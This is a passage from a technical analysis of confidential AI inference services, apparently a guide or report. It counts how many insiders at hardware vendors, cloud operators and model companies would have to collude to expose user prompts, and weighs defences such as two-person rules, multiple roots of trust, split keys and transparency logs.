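An attack on the example service needs accomplices at two companies, not three. With a false certificate from the CPU vendor, the attacker still needs a GPU report, but Chuang and colleagues were able to use a genuine one from another machine. Unless the service checks that the CPU and GPU reports come from the same machine, the attacker does not need an accomplice at the GPU vendor.

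Trask and colleagues describe a borderline case, a pilot that tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from outside evaluators, inside an NVIDIA H100's TEE on Google Cloud. Google owned the model and ran the machines, and the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from Google. The argument could still apply because other companies made the protected hardware. If the pilot had used Google's own TPUs, Google could have supplied both parts of the attack itself.

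### Why users cannot avoid trusting the hardware maker

Anderson and colleagues go further than the collusion argument. They reason that because the hardware has to process the prompt in readable form, its maker can always add a hidden channel that leaks the prompt. No attestation report can rule this out, because the same company designed the component that produces the report.

Cryptography might overturn this argument by removing the need for readable prompts. With fully homomorphic encryption, a hidden channel would leak only ciphertext, and with multi-party computation, a channel at one provider would leak only blinded data. Anderson and colleagues accept this in theory but rule out both techniques for a modern model because they require too much computation.

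They wrote this in November 2025 and expected it to hold for the foreseeable future. The 2026 pilot is consistent with their view. Its participants wanted to compute a joint result from secrets that neither side would reveal, which is what multi-party computation is for, but they used a TEE and put its computing overhead at less than 5%. The pilot shows what a well-resourced team found practical for a relatively small commercial model, but it doesn't measure how far the cryptographic methods have come. The designer of a service meant to last for years should therefore reassess those methods before each new generation of hardware.

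Anderson and colleagues also conclude more than the argument supports. It shows that users have to trust whoever makes the inference hardware, but not that the same company has to run the machines, check the attestation reports and hold the decryption keys. They call Google's power to extract user data "logically unavoidable", but this follows only because Google chose to build its own chips. A company that buys its accelerators elsewhere still has to trust the maker, but the maker's staff do not automatically control the buyer's network.

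Even if multi-party computation became practical, it would not remove the need to trust the hardware maker either. If every provider bought its processors from the same vendor, the vendor could collect all the blinded pieces through a hidden channel in those processors and reassemble them without any provider knowing.

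## Counting the people an attack needs

The tables so far show the fewest people needed for each attack on its own. An attacker can choose the easiest one, so a service's collusion threshold depends on its weakest point at the time, including any vulnerability the cloud operator has not yet patched. Counting people also requires care because one person may hold several powers and one manager may direct several people.

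### The procedure

An assessor can do the count in five steps:

1. **Define the breach.** State what the attacker obtains and when. Reading one user's prompts today and reading everybody's for a year may take different people.
2. **Write each attack as the powers it requires.** Reading memory with an interposer, for example, requires someone to open the server and someone to control its hypervisor and BIOS. Note any condition that also has to hold, such as an unpatched flaw.
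3. **Replace the powers with people.** List everyone who can use each power, including contractors, staff with emergency access and anyone who covers for an absent colleague. A person with two of the powers counts once.
4. **Remove redundant members.** If a group would still succeed without one of its members, drop that member. If the list then contains a group and a smaller part of the same group, cross out the larger one.
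5. **Take the smallest group left.** Its size is the collusion threshold. Keep the rest of the list, because the threshold may change with the next patch or reorganisation.

The third step is the hardest for an outsider. Anderson and colleagues reviewed two sets of rules on who may administer Google's Private AI Compute servers, a looser set for when staff install or repair a server and a stricter one for when the service is running. They found both sets reasonable, but said that confirming they were complete and correctly implemented would take significant extra work. A customer with less access will have to rely on the operator's own list of who can do what, and should say so beside the result.

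#### Where the method comes from

Safety engineers count equipment failures in much the same way. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Fault Tree Handbook*. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down through its causes, showing which are sufficient alone and which must occur together. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the event, but not if any one of them is removed. If corrupt insiders take the place of failed components, a minimal cut set becomes a minimal colluding set.

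One of the handbook's examples is a reactor that receives water from two pumps through a single valve. Let C mean that the valve fails closed, and A and B that the first and second pumps fail. With "+" for "or" and "·" for "and", an analyst might describe the loss of water as:

(A + B + C) · (C + A·B)

Multiplying this out gives several combinations, including A·C, in which the first pump and the valve both fail. A·C is redundant because the valve's failure alone stops the water. Removing every redundant combination leaves C + A·B, which means that the water stops if the valve fails or if both pumps fail. The fourth step of the count removes redundant combinations of people in the same way.

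The *Fault Tree Handbook* also describes the most common error students made when analyzing a tank that bursts if its pump runs for too long. They went straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch and missed a relay that can burst the tank by failing alone. The handbook attributes 86% of the risk to that relay, and less than 0.1% to the three combinations involving the switch. An assessor who starts from a well-known attack and looks only for the people it needs may similarly overlook an administrator who could carry out an attack alone.

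In cryptography, secret sharing splits a secret into pieces so that only certain groups of people can reconstruct it. The collection of those groups is called the access structure. The simplest kind lets any group of a fixed size recover the secret, such as any three people out of five. The colluding sets of an inference service also form an access structure, although nobody designed it. Adding people to a group never removes the powers it already has, so we only need to list the minimal groups.

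The comparison with "any three out of five" is limited because the staff of an inference service are not interchangeable. A technician and an administrator together may be able to read a server's memory even if ten technicians cannot. A threshold therefore means little unless the assessor also says which roles the people hold.

### How approval rules and quorums affect the count

Under multi-party approval, nobody may use a certain power without another person's agreement. Code review is one form of it, as Google explains in its advice on securing the software supply chain.

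Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how such a rule works at a large company. Borg is the system that runs software in Google's data centres, and Borg Prime is its central controller. An ordinary change to a service that handles user data goes through four stages:

- An engineer writes the change, and at least one other engineer approves it.
- An isolated build system compiles the approved code and signs a record of the source it used.
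- Staff responsible for running the service deploy the result.
- Borg Prime checks that the software meets the service's policy before giving it the credentials it needs to identify itself to other services.

The same review applies to configuration settings and to the policy itself, so an engineer cannot loosen the rule alone. Putting harmful code into production therefore takes two people, the author and the reviewer. The person who deploys it need not know about the plan, since deploying approved software is their job.

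The count should also account for exceptions to the rule. In an emergency, a developer can override the block and run code that nobody has reviewed. Google requires a written justification but mentions no second approver. It keeps a snapshot of the code and notifies both its central security team and the team that owns the service. The override therefore relies on detection instead of prevention, and one person may be enough for an attack until someone responds to the notification. In rare cases a service can also opt out of the block, and Google then relies on a check that runs at least once a day. Google also says it often lacks the same review controls for outside developers' changes to the open-source code it uses.

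The document predates Private AI Compute, so anyone assessing that service should ask Google whether the emergency override works there and whether software deployed through the override could obtain a token from Borg Prime.

An approval system also counts accounts rather than people. Google's (2019) definition of insider risk, as first published, included an outsider who uses an employee's stolen credentials. Someone who has stolen the credentials of both an author and a reviewer can satisfy a two-person rule alone.

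#### Quorums for keys

A quorum applies the same idea to a secret key by requiring a minimum number of designated people to take part before anyone can use it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) covers the key at the top of the chain of signatures for the internet's domain names, and requires three of seven Crypto Officers to activate the hardware that holds it. The officers must come from organisationally separate parties and have no affiliation with the bodies that manage the root zone.

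Seven officers can form 35 groups of three, so an attacker has many options. The requirement that the three work for separate organisations offsets much of this, because no single manager can give orders to all of them. When a chip vendor says its signing key needs a quorum, customers should ask where the members work as well as how many there are.

A quorum protects only the steps that require one. Thierry M criticized the early arrangements for the domain-name key on a mailing list, pointing out that the designers had no formal dual-control rule for moving the key between two secure sites. He thought tamper-evident packaging was its only protection in transit and suggested a quorum of couriers, though he said he would still trust the signatures. For an inference service, the equivalent steps to check are backup, transport, recovery after a failure and hardware replacement.

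### Counting for the example service

The count below depends on how the companies behind the example service organise their staff. All of these arrangements are assumptions:

- The model company requires an author, two reviewers and a release manager for each release. The release manager adds the new measurement to the approved list. This is stricter than the arrangement with one author and one approver considered earlier.
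- The CPU vendor requires two employees to act together to certify an attestation key.
- The cloud operator keeps technicians and administrators apart. A single administrator can change the hypervisor, install host firmware and redirect traffic, and nobody outside that team can do any of these things.
- The verifier rejects chips that the cloud operator has not endorsed, so a server bought second-hand is no use to an attacker.
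- The client checks the raw attestation report as well as the verifier's token, so a false token is not enough.

| Attack | People it needs | Number | Minimal before the patch? | Minimal after the patch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered release | Author, two reviewers, release manager | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Forged certificate and diverted traffic | Two employees of the CPU vendor, one administrator | 3 | No | Yes |
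| Physical extraction | One technician, one administrator | 2 | No | Yes |
| Unpatched flaw on the host | One administrator | 1 | Yes | No longer works |

The collusion threshold is one person while the flaw remains unpatched and two afterwards. Adding a third reviewer would raise the first row from four people to five but leave both thresholds unchanged. The model company could therefore spend a good deal on code review and still leave its users exposed to the same administrator acting alone.

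The two groups marked "No" are off the list because they have redundant members. Both include an administrator who can exploit the unpatched flaw alone, so the technician and the CPU vendor's employees are unnecessary. Once the cloud operator installs the patch, the administrator needs them again and both groups return to the list, so an assessor who had discarded the longer list would have to start again.

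The same list shows whose honesty would be enough to prevent a breach. The handbook calls the equivalent in a fault tree a minimal path set, a smallest collection of failures whose absence guarantees that the unwanted event does not happen. In the water system, it is enough for the valve and either pump to work. In the example service, it is enough for every administrator and every release manager to be honest, because each attack in the table needs at least one of them. The companies should therefore start with these two teams when they decide whose background to check and whose work to monitor.

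### Why the number of role-holders matters

A threshold of two means that a technician and an administrator could carry out the attack together. It does not measure how many people hold each role, and the attacker needs only one suitable person in each.

Suppose each employee is corruptible with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that a team of *n* people contains at least one corruptible person is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 39.5% for 50 technicians and 18.2% for 20 administrators. The chance that both teams contain a corruptible person is the product of the two, about 7.2%.

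Multiplying 1% by 1% gives 0.01%, which is the chance for one particular technician and one particular administrator. With 50 technicians and 20 administrators there are 1,000 possible pairs, so the chance that at least one pair exists is higher.

| Technicians | Administrators | Chance that both teams contain a corruptible person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 20 | 7.2% |

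By these figures, patching the host flaw helps less than the higher threshold suggests. Before the patch, the attacker needs only one corruptible administrator, and the chance that one exists is 18.2%. The patch raises the threshold to two people, but the chance that the necessary corruptible people exist falls only to 7.2%. Cutting the two teams to ten and five people leaves the threshold at two and reduces that chance to 0.5%.

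The 1% is invented, so the results are not an estimate of real risk. They also give only the chance that two suitable people exist, not the chance that they find each other and agree to act. However, an outsider who approaches many employees could bring them together. The calculation should include everyone who holds a role while the service is running, so high turnover increases the number of people counted.

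### When one decision moves several people

The *Fault Tree Handbook* multiplies the probabilities of separate failures in its calculation for the tank, assuming the failures are independent. That may be reasonable for a relay and a switch, but it is less so for colleagues, who have the same managers and often the same grievances.

In the altered release example, suppose the model company's release team has 12 members, any four of whom could fill the four roles, and each member independently has a 1% chance of being corruptible. The chance that at least four are corruptible is then about one in 200,000. Now suppose the head of the team could get any four members to do the work, and also has a 1% chance of being corruptible. The chance of a breach through this team rises to at least 1%, roughly 2,000 times the earlier figure, although the attack still takes four people to carry out.

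An owner can have the same effect across companies that look separate from outside. A court or a government can have it across companies with different owners, if it has authority over all of them. An assessor should therefore count the employers, and the decisions that would have to go the attacker's way, as well as the people:

| Attack | People | Employers | Fewest independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
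| Altered release | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Forged certificate and diverted traffic | 3 | 2 | 2, or 1 if one owner or government can direct both companies |
| Physical extraction | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unpatched flaw on the host | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The altered release needs the most people, but the model company's management could start it with a single decision. The forged certificate needs fewer people and is the only attack in the table that requires two companies. Which attack is harder depends on whether the user worries more about rogue employees or an employer acting under pressure.

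The number of people still matters when an order comes from above. Each employee who receives the order may refuse, resign or tell someone outside, so an order to four people is harder to keep secret than an order to one. This protection weakens if a court forbids the employees to speak, or if a manager can divide the work so that no one recognises its purpose. Customers should ask which countries' courts can give orders to each company, and whether employees can report an improper instruction to someone outside their chain of command.

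### What is known about two-person rules

Two-person rules rest on the assumption that corrupting two people is harder than corrupting one. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants at the University of Munich and found the opposite.

Some participants played bribers and others played officials. A briber could send money to an official, who could refuse it, keep it and do nothing, or return the favour. Returning the favour benefited the briber but took a larger sum from other participants or from a donation to charity. In some sessions one official decided alone. In others two officials had to agree, so either could block the deal. If they still disagreed after a second attempt, they could exchange messages for a minute. The same people played together for ten rounds.

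Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two officials, the rate was 47% when each received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If two officials had decided independently at the single official's rate, about 6% of the deals would have succeeded. Schikora examined the messages and concluded that pairs were better at working out how to profit from repeated favours, and that arguments about the harm to others did not prevail.

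This is a serious reason not to multiply probabilities, but a data centre differs from the laboratory in ways that probably favour the rule. The participants earned about €14 on average and remained anonymous to each other. An official could block a deal but could not report the other official for proposing it. In a data centre, an administrator who suggests a crime to a technician risks dismissal and prosecution if the technician reports it.

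Other experiments are less discouraging. In *Do two bribe less than one?* (2019), Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch applied the rule to the people offering bribes instead of those receiving them. The rule made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when participants played repeatedly. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021) combined experiments in which people could lie together, covering 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants. Leib, one of the researchers, reports that dishonesty spreads within groups, but groups are more honest when they believe their lies harm others.

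Leib suggests that managers respond to even small acts of deceit and make the harm to others more prominent. She also suggests leniency for people who took part in wrongdoing but come forward. An inference service could readily adopt such leniency. If technicians can confess without severe punishment, an administrator has more reason to fear asking one for help with an attack.

Criminals try to recruit insiders. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed a group of its overseas support agents to copy customers' data. Later that year the BBC journalist Joe Tidy reported that a ransomware gang had offered him a share of the proceeds for access to the BBC's systems. He told his editors instead. The Coinbase case shows why it is a poor assumption that insiders are corrupted independently of each other, since the same criminals recruited several people.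 Neither case tests a two-person rule, because nothing in the public accounts suggests that the criminals needed two employees to approve the same action.

The evidence supports using two-person rules, which at least remove the attacks that one person can carry out alone, but it does not justify treating the second person as an independent obstacle with a known probability of failure. A rule is likely to work better if the second person has a different manager and can safely report what they were asked to do.

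### Whether unwitting helpers count

An attack may depend on people who do not know they are helping. A reviewer might approve a change without noticing the leak in it, or a technician might install a part because it is on a repair order. The attack uses these people's powers, but nobody has to bribe or threaten them.

Google says its approval system limits what an employee can do alone, whether that person is malicious, has lost control of their account or received access by accident. The assessor should likewise ignore intent when listing powers, but should then count, for each attack, how many people have to act and how many of them have to know they are taking part in an attack.

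**Example – One administrator who knows**

The example service has patched the host flaw. An administrator at the cloud operator orders a routine server repair and arranges for the technician to receive a part that contains an interposer.

The technician follows the order and installs the part. The attack has used two people's powers, which matches the count, but only the administrator knows about it. Users would be wrong to take a threshold of two to mean that two employees had to agree to betray them.

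The altered release requires four people to act, but one can plan the attack alone if the other three miss what the change does. The forged certificate requires three people to act, and probably two of them have to know about the attack, one at the CPU vendor and one at the cloud operator. The third, also at the vendor, might sign believing the request is genuine.

The best remedy depends on how many of the people an attack needs must know about it. If the attack can succeed through deception, the people who approve each step need more information, such as an independent record of where a spare part came from or a tool that shows a reviewer what data a change can reach. If everyone involved has to know, putting them under different managers and protecting those who report being asked to take part helps more. After patching, the example service should describe its position as "two people must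 act and at least one must know", and add that both may work for the cloud operator.

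## Raising the number by dividing trust

Some designers try to raise the collusion threshold by dividing trust among several companies, so that an attacker needs accomplices in more than one of them.

Whether dividing trust raises the number of insiders an attack needs depends on how the parties are combined. Suppose that corrupting vendor A takes two employees and corrupting vendor B takes three. If an attack succeeds only when both vendors fail, it needs five people. If either failure is enough, it needs only two, and adding B has just given the attacker another option. Adding B in this way also makes a failure more likely. If each vendor independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1.99%, almost double the risk with one vendor.

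For each party a design adds, an assessor should ask whether an attacker needs that party in addition to the others or could use it in place of one of them. The answer may differ between attacks on the same service.

### Two roots of trust in Apple's service on Google Cloud

Apple's service on Google Cloud relies on Google's Titan chip, Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, Titan protects the start-up process and the machine's integrity. Apple says its software attestation has "at least two separate roots of trust from independent vendors" for components that could leak user data if compromised.

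InfoQ (2026) takes this to mean that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone is not enough to break the verification chain. That is a fair reading, but Apple's statement covers only attestation, not the prompt's isolation afterwards, so it does not rule out a single vendor exposing a prompt.

An Intel insider can forge attestation evidence by certifying a false key and using it to sign a report for altered software. If the user's device also requires matching evidence from Google's Titan chip, the insider needs an accomplice at Google. The second root of trust therefore raises the number of people who must collude.

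The prompt is in plaintext on the GPU, and also on the CPU if the CPU's TEE decrypts it first. A hidden channel in the GPU would leak the prompt even if the evidence from Intel and Google were accurate. A flaw in TDX could expose the CPU's copy even if NVIDIA had done everything right. Either failure is enough to expose the prompt, so using two vendors gives it no extra protection. NVIDIA tells users that nobody, "not even the system's builders", can look at their data, but two roots of trust can't guarantee that.

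Removing a party helps more against this second attack than adding one. If only the GPU can decrypt the prompt and the CPU just forwards ciphertext, a flaw in the CPU's isolation no longer exposes the prompt directly.

The design may help most against a lone administrator at the cloud operator. Apple treats the firmware and the host's operating system as trusted software and applies its transparency rules to both. An administrator exploiting a processor flaw usually has to alter the hypervisor or the host's firmware. If the second root measures that software and the device rejects anything unfamiliar, the administrator also needs a way to falsify the measurement. However, Google both makes Titan and runs the machines, so anyone who could help falsify it would have the same employer as the administrator.

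Neither root protects users from Apple's release staff. Apple devices accept any PCC software Apple has approved. If that software leaked prompts, both roots would accurately confirm that it was running.

Apple's announcement does not say which two roots of trust cover each component. Apple promised more technical detail, including an updated security guide later in 2026. Until an assessor has a list of who owns each component's roots, the safest assumption is that the two-vendor rule only makes evidence harder to forge.

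The main burden is the engineering work. Apple and Google developed an open-source host stack specifically for this service, and few customers could ask a cloud operator to do the same. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say the work will benefit all Google Cloud customers.

### Splitting a secret across clouds

The messaging service Signal has divided trust further, though for a much simpler task than inference. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes SVR3, a service that lets users who have lost their phone recover a secret key with a PIN, without Signal ever holding the key.

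SVR3 runs on three types of TEE in three clouds: Intel SGX at Microsoft Azure, AMD SEV-SNP at Google and Nitro at AWS. It works like this:

1. The user's device checks the attestation of a server in each cloud.
2. Each cloud's servers create their own secret key for that user.
3. To recover the secret, the device sends each cloud a blinded version of the PIN. The server combines it with its key and returns the result without learning the PIN.
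4. The device needs all three results to rebuild the secret.
5. Each cloud counts the attempts and deletes its key when the user's limit is reached.

An attacker who has broken into two of the three clouds can recover the secret only by guessing the PIN within the allowed number of attempts. Controlling all three removes that limit, and the attacker would soon guess a short PIN.

Connell and colleagues calculate that an attacker gets at most *nu*/(*t* + 1) guesses, rounded down, where *n* is the number of clouds, *u* is the limit on attempts at each, and *t* + 1 is the number of clouds needed for recovery. Signal uses *n* = 3 and *t* = 2, which gives at most *u* guesses. If any two clouds were enough, users could still recover their secrets when one cloud failed, but an attacker would get up to one and a half times as many guesses and would need to compromise only two clouds to escape the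 limit.

#### What it costs

The servers cost only $0.0025 per user per year, according to Connell and colleagues. Contacting all three clouds takes 365 milliseconds on average, and attestation accounts for about 30% of that time.

Dividing trust this way makes the system less reliable, because all three clouds have to be working. If one loses its data, users who no longer have their device lose their secret for good. Signal accepts this risk, and says in the notes to its source code that it will "happily discard every secret in the system" to avoid leaking one. Updates are also slow, because servers running different versions cannot share data. Each user's device has to move the secret to the new version, so Signal must run both versions at once for about 90 days.

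That attitude to reliability would be hard to copy in an inference service, because people may send prompts all day but recover a key only once every few years, if ever.

#### How many people it takes to defeat

An attack on the servers needs at least one insider or one unpatched flaw in each of the three clouds. No manager at Microsoft, Google or Amazon can give orders to staff at the other two.

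But Signal writes the app, which contains the list of measurements it will accept. Connell and colleagues acknowledge that users rely on the app Signal releases, which is open source so that outsiders can inspect it. Someone who could release a malicious app could take the secret directly from the phone, without needing any of the clouds. The collusion threshold is therefore the number of people needed across the three clouds or the number needed to release a malicious app, whichever is smaller.

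The design also assumes that an attacker is unlikely to break all three types of TEE before somebody notices and replaces the affected servers. But a patient attacker might steal one piece of a secret this year and another next year. *TeeDAO* (2026) periodically refreshes the pieces so that those stolen at different times cannot be combined. In *Deploying decryption oracles for fun and non-profit*, Gupta, Kaptchuk and Miers (2026) criticize existing backup systems for not making recovery from a server break-in a main design goal. They add that some proposals implicitly rely on the TEE makers' certificates.

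Separate accounts with one cloud operator would not give the same protection. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) argues that if two parties' servers are in one cloud data centre, a single malicious employee could see the memory of both. But parties that exchange a lot of data work fastest when their servers are close together, ideally in the same rack.

#### What it can do for an inference service

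Each of Signal's clouds can do its part of the calculation without seeing the whole secret. A language model needs the whole prompt, and computing on split data is still too slow for a modern model. So even if an inference service splits the key that decrypts the prompt, it has to reassemble the key or the prompt wherever the model runs.

**Example – Three key holders and one forged report**

The example service splits its decryption key among three companies in three clouds. Each company releases its piece only to a server with an acceptable attestation report.

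Two employees of the CPU vendor certify a false key and use it to sign a report for an unprotected computer. An administrator at the cloud operator sends users' requests there. The three companies check the report separately, find nothing wrong and hand over their pieces.

Dividing the key among three companies makes it much harder to steal from storage, since the thief would have to compromise all three. But an attack that uses a forged report still needs three people, the same number as before, because all three companies rely on the same vendor's signature. Dividing the key would help against forgery only if each company required different evidence.

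### Running varied copies of a model

Engineers sometimes protect a program by running several different versions of it and comparing the results, since a bug in one version is unlikely to affect the others in the same way. *MVTEE* (Qin and Gu, 2025) applies this to inference in TEEs.

One design splits a model into parts and runs several variants of each part, each in its own TEE. The variants use different software libraries, compilers or arrangements of the same calculation. A monitor in another TEE sends the same input to every variant of a part, compares the outputs at a checkpoint and passes the result on. By default, all variants must agree. In a faster mode, the monitor continues once a majority agree and deals with any disagreement at the next checkpoint.

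This helps against attacks that change the model's answers. For example, one known attack flips a single bit in a widely used mathematics library, so a variant built on another library would give a different result. To change an answer unnoticed, the attacker has to corrupt every variant in the same way or compromise the monitor.

Running several variants does much less for secrecy. Every variant of the first part receives the user's full input, so an attacker needs to compromise only one to leak it, and three variants offer three targets. If a compromised variant copies the prompt and then answers correctly, the monitor has no disagreement to detect. The monitor is also a single point of failure because it sees the input too.

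The variants may be less independent than they look. The prototype runs on Intel SGX and TDX, so every variant depends on Intel. Qin and Gu also leave side channels out of their analysis. In the example service, one release team would probably build every variant, and the same four people could put a leak in one of them.

Qin and Gu measured the slowdown on seven image-recognition models, all far smaller than a modern language model. With three variants of one part out of five, each request took 19% to 129% longer. With three variants of each of three parts, requests took 64% to 176% longer. When the system processed several requests at once, one in each part of the model, its throughput was 86% to 111% of the original model's, but the original was not divided into parts and could not overlap requests in this way.

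### What each design does to the example service

The following table shows how the count for the patched example service would change. It assumes that the second root of trust belongs to a new vendor, which also requires two employees to certify a key.

| Attack | People needed now | With a second root of trust | With the key split among three companies | With varied copies of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
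| Altered release | 4 | 4 | 4, or more if each company has to approve every release | 4, if one team builds every copy |
| Forged certificate and diverted traffic | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical extraction | 2 | 2, or up to 4 if the second root also covers the host's software | 2 | 2 |

The threshold stays at two insiders in almost every case. Only a second root of trust that also covers the host's software might raise it, because the administrator who helps the technician would then have to hide changes to the hypervisor and BIOS. An operator who cannot get such a root would do better to spend the money on monitoring technicians and administrators.

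### Putting a price on collusion

Trask and colleagues ask users to trust that the cloud operator and the chip vendor have too little incentive to collude. In *TEEBFT*, Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou (2025) tried to calculate how large the incentive would have to be. They build on Proof of Cloud and study blockchains that keep secrets in TEEs at several cloud operators. They assume that an operator with physical access can always extract a TEE's secrets, so only the fear of getting caught deters operators.

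Their model has four quantities:

- *K* is the number of operators who have to act together.
- *p* is the probability that the group is caught.
- *F* is what each member loses if that happens.
- The prize is what the group gains if it succeeds, which the members share equally.

If everyone else takes part, a member who joins can expect to gain (1 − *p*) × prize/*K* and to lose *p* × *F*. Joining does not pay if the loss is larger:

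(1 − *p*) × prize/*K* < *p* × *F*

Multiplying by *K* and dividing by (1 − *p*) gives the largest prize that the penalties can deter:

prize < *K* × *F* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Shamis and colleagues assume five operators, three of which must collude. They set *F* at $135 billion, the loss from a 7.5% fall in the share price of a company worth $1.8 trillion, and *p* at 15%. The limit is then 3 × $135 billion × 0.15/0.85, or about $71.5 billion. They also assume that thieves could extract only 6% of the value in the system before suspicion, patches or the market's reaction stopped them. Dividing the limit by 0.06 gives the value the system could safely hold, about $1.19 trillion.

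A larger prize does not guarantee collusion. In the model, it is always sensible for an operator to refuse if they expect the others to refuse, because anyone who starts recruiting risks being caught without gaining anything.

The $135 billion is a generous value for *F* even by the model's own logic. Shamis and colleagues show that a group would recruit the operators with the least to lose, so *F* should be the loss facing the third-largest of the five. Elsewhere they assume that losses shrink with rank, so that the third-largest operator has a third as much at stake as the largest. *F* would then be $45 billion, and the system could safely hold about $400 billion. The published figure holds only if at least three of the five operators each have $135 billion or more to lose.

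#### Applying the model to people

A fall in the share price hurts shareholders. A technician who sells access to prompts would lose a job, some savings and perhaps their freedom, but none of the $135 billion. The formula should therefore use what the individual stands to lose.

The table below uses an invented value for *F*, $5 million per person. It shows how the formula behaves and does not estimate any real risk. The results leave out the 6%, because a thief who wants one politician's conversations does not need to drain a market.

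| People needed | Chance of being caught | Largest prize deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | $0.8 million |
| 3 | 15% | $2.6 million |
| 2 | 15% | $1.8 million |
| 2 | 50% | $10 million |

With the same three participants and the same 15%, the deterrent falls from $71.5 billion to about $2.6 million. A ransomware gang or a commercial rival might well pay more than that for a large collection of private prompts.

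Within this model, a designer gains more from better detection than from another approver. In the last two rows, requiring a third person raises the deterred prize from $1.8 million to $2.6 million, whereas catching half of all attempts raises it to $10 million.

#### Where the 15% comes from

Shamis and colleagues take their detection rate from a 1991 price-fixing study. Its authors, Bryant and Eckard, estimated that a cartel had a 13% to 17% chance of being caught in a given year. Shamis and colleagues admit the figure is uncertain, since nobody has good data on undetected collusion. They suggest that TEE attacks might be easier to catch because they leave physical traces and faulty attestations.

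Some attacks probably are, but a cartel has to keep prices high for years where its customers can see them, while someone can fit an interposer in minutes, and a wrongly certified key may leave no trace.

The two percentages also cover different periods. The 15% is an annual rate, but 6% of the value is roughly what changes hands in a month on the stock markets that Shamis and colleagues use as a guide. If the risk of being caught is spread evenly over the year and the group only has to escape notice for that month, *p* is about 1.3%. The system could then safely hold about $92 billion instead of $1.19 trillion. Detection after the theft would still bring penalties, so the right figure is probably between the two.

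#### Whether each member adds a separate risk

In the model, each member independently has about a 5.3% chance of giving the group away, so a group of three has a 15% chance of being caught. With five members, that chance would rise to 24%, and the largest prize at which collusion is still deterred would rise from $71.5 billion to about $210 billion, because each extra participant takes a share of the prize and adds a risk of exposure.

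Colleagues' risks of being detected are less likely to be independent. If the administrator in the plot controls the logs that would expose the technician, including the technician adds little risk. Their connection can also increase the risk, because one frightened participant who confesses may expose the whole group. An operator can at least keep the logs where the administrators cannot alter them.

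#### Attackers who are not after money

The formula assumes that everyone weighs a profit against a penalty. An intelligence service may want one dissident's prompts at almost any price, and it can protect the people who help it from prosecution. If it can also punish those who refuse, the threat of punishment encourages collusion. Raising *F* has little effect on such an attacker, and the data's estimated sale price has little bearing on what it will do.

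One government may also have authority over every company in a design. Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which run the three clouds behind Signal's service, are all American. So are Apple, Intel, NVIDIA and Google, the four companies behind Apple's expanded service.

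## Making every change a public claim

Adding vendors or splitting keys leaves the example service's threshold at two in most cases. Another approach is to make attacks harder to hide. If insiders must publish a signed statement about altered software before they can run it, people outside the company can check that statement.

Signing each release is not enough. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* describes a phone maker that signs its updates. Someone who steals the signing key can send a malicious update to one user, and the maker cannot detect it. An inference service has the same problem if its client accepts any measurement the release team has signed.

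### Who makes a claim and who can refute it

A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which anyone can detect later alteration or deletion. Hutchinson, an engineer on Google's TrustFabric team, works on Trillian, open-source software for running such logs, and has given a talk on how to describe who does what around one. The written version, Trillian's *Claimant Model*, has five parts:

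- The **claimant** makes a claim.
- The **statement** is the signed form of that claim.
- The **believer** relies on the claim to do something it would not do if the claim were false.
- The **verifier** can find out whether the claim is true.
- The **arbiter** hears about false claims from the verifier and acts on them.

On the web, a certificate authority (the claimant) signs a certificate (the statement), claiming that it is authorized to certify a key for a domain. The browser (the believer) accepts the certificate and opens a connection. Only the domain's owner (the verifier) can check whether the authority had permission. If the authority lied, the browser's maker (the arbiter) can stop accepting its certificates. Owners cannot refute certificates they never see, so Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, was designed to let them find every certificate that browsers have accepted.

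The model has three requirements. The claimant must sign the statement, so that the claimant cannot later change or deny it. Anyone must be able to work out the claim from the statement alone. The claim must also be falsifiable, as "the software with this hash sends prompts to nobody except the user" is and "We take privacy seriously" is not. A testable claim is a specific signed or published statement for which we can say what observation would disprove it and who could make that observation.

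Many statements contain several claims that need different verifiers. Google TrustFabric's tutorial *The Claimant Model* splits a phone update into three claims: the update has a certain hash, no other update has the same version number, and the software works correctly and has no known attack vectors. The maker's security team can check the first two, but the third needs a security company to analyse the update. An assessor should split a service's promises in the same way. If only the claimant's employees can verify one of them, no outsider can refute it.

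### From a published binary to a refused connection

For an inference service, the mechanism has four steps:

1. The service operator publishes the server software as a binary, the compiled file that the machines run.
2. It enters the software's hash in a transparency log.
3. The client compares the measurement in the attestation report with the log and refuses to send a prompt if the measurement is missing.
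4. Outsiders download the binary, confirm that it matches the logged hash and look for anything that leaks prompts.

The third step forces insiders to use the log. If the client skips it, insiders can run unlogged software and the public record will still look correct.

#### Inclusion and consistency proofs

A phone should not have to download the whole log to find one entry. Most logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. The log operator signs the root. For a log of four releases with hashes h1 to h4, where H is the hash function:

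- h12 = H(h1, h2)
- h34 = H(h3, h4)
- R4 = H(h12, h34)

An inclusion proof shows that a release is in the log. To prove that the third release is there, the log operator supplies h4 and h12. The client computes h3 from the measurement it received, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and checks that the result equals the signed root, R4. Even in a log with a million entries, a proof needs only about 20 hashes. IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2023), a draft standard for software supply chains, uses such proofs so that suppliers can show anyone that they have registered a statement.

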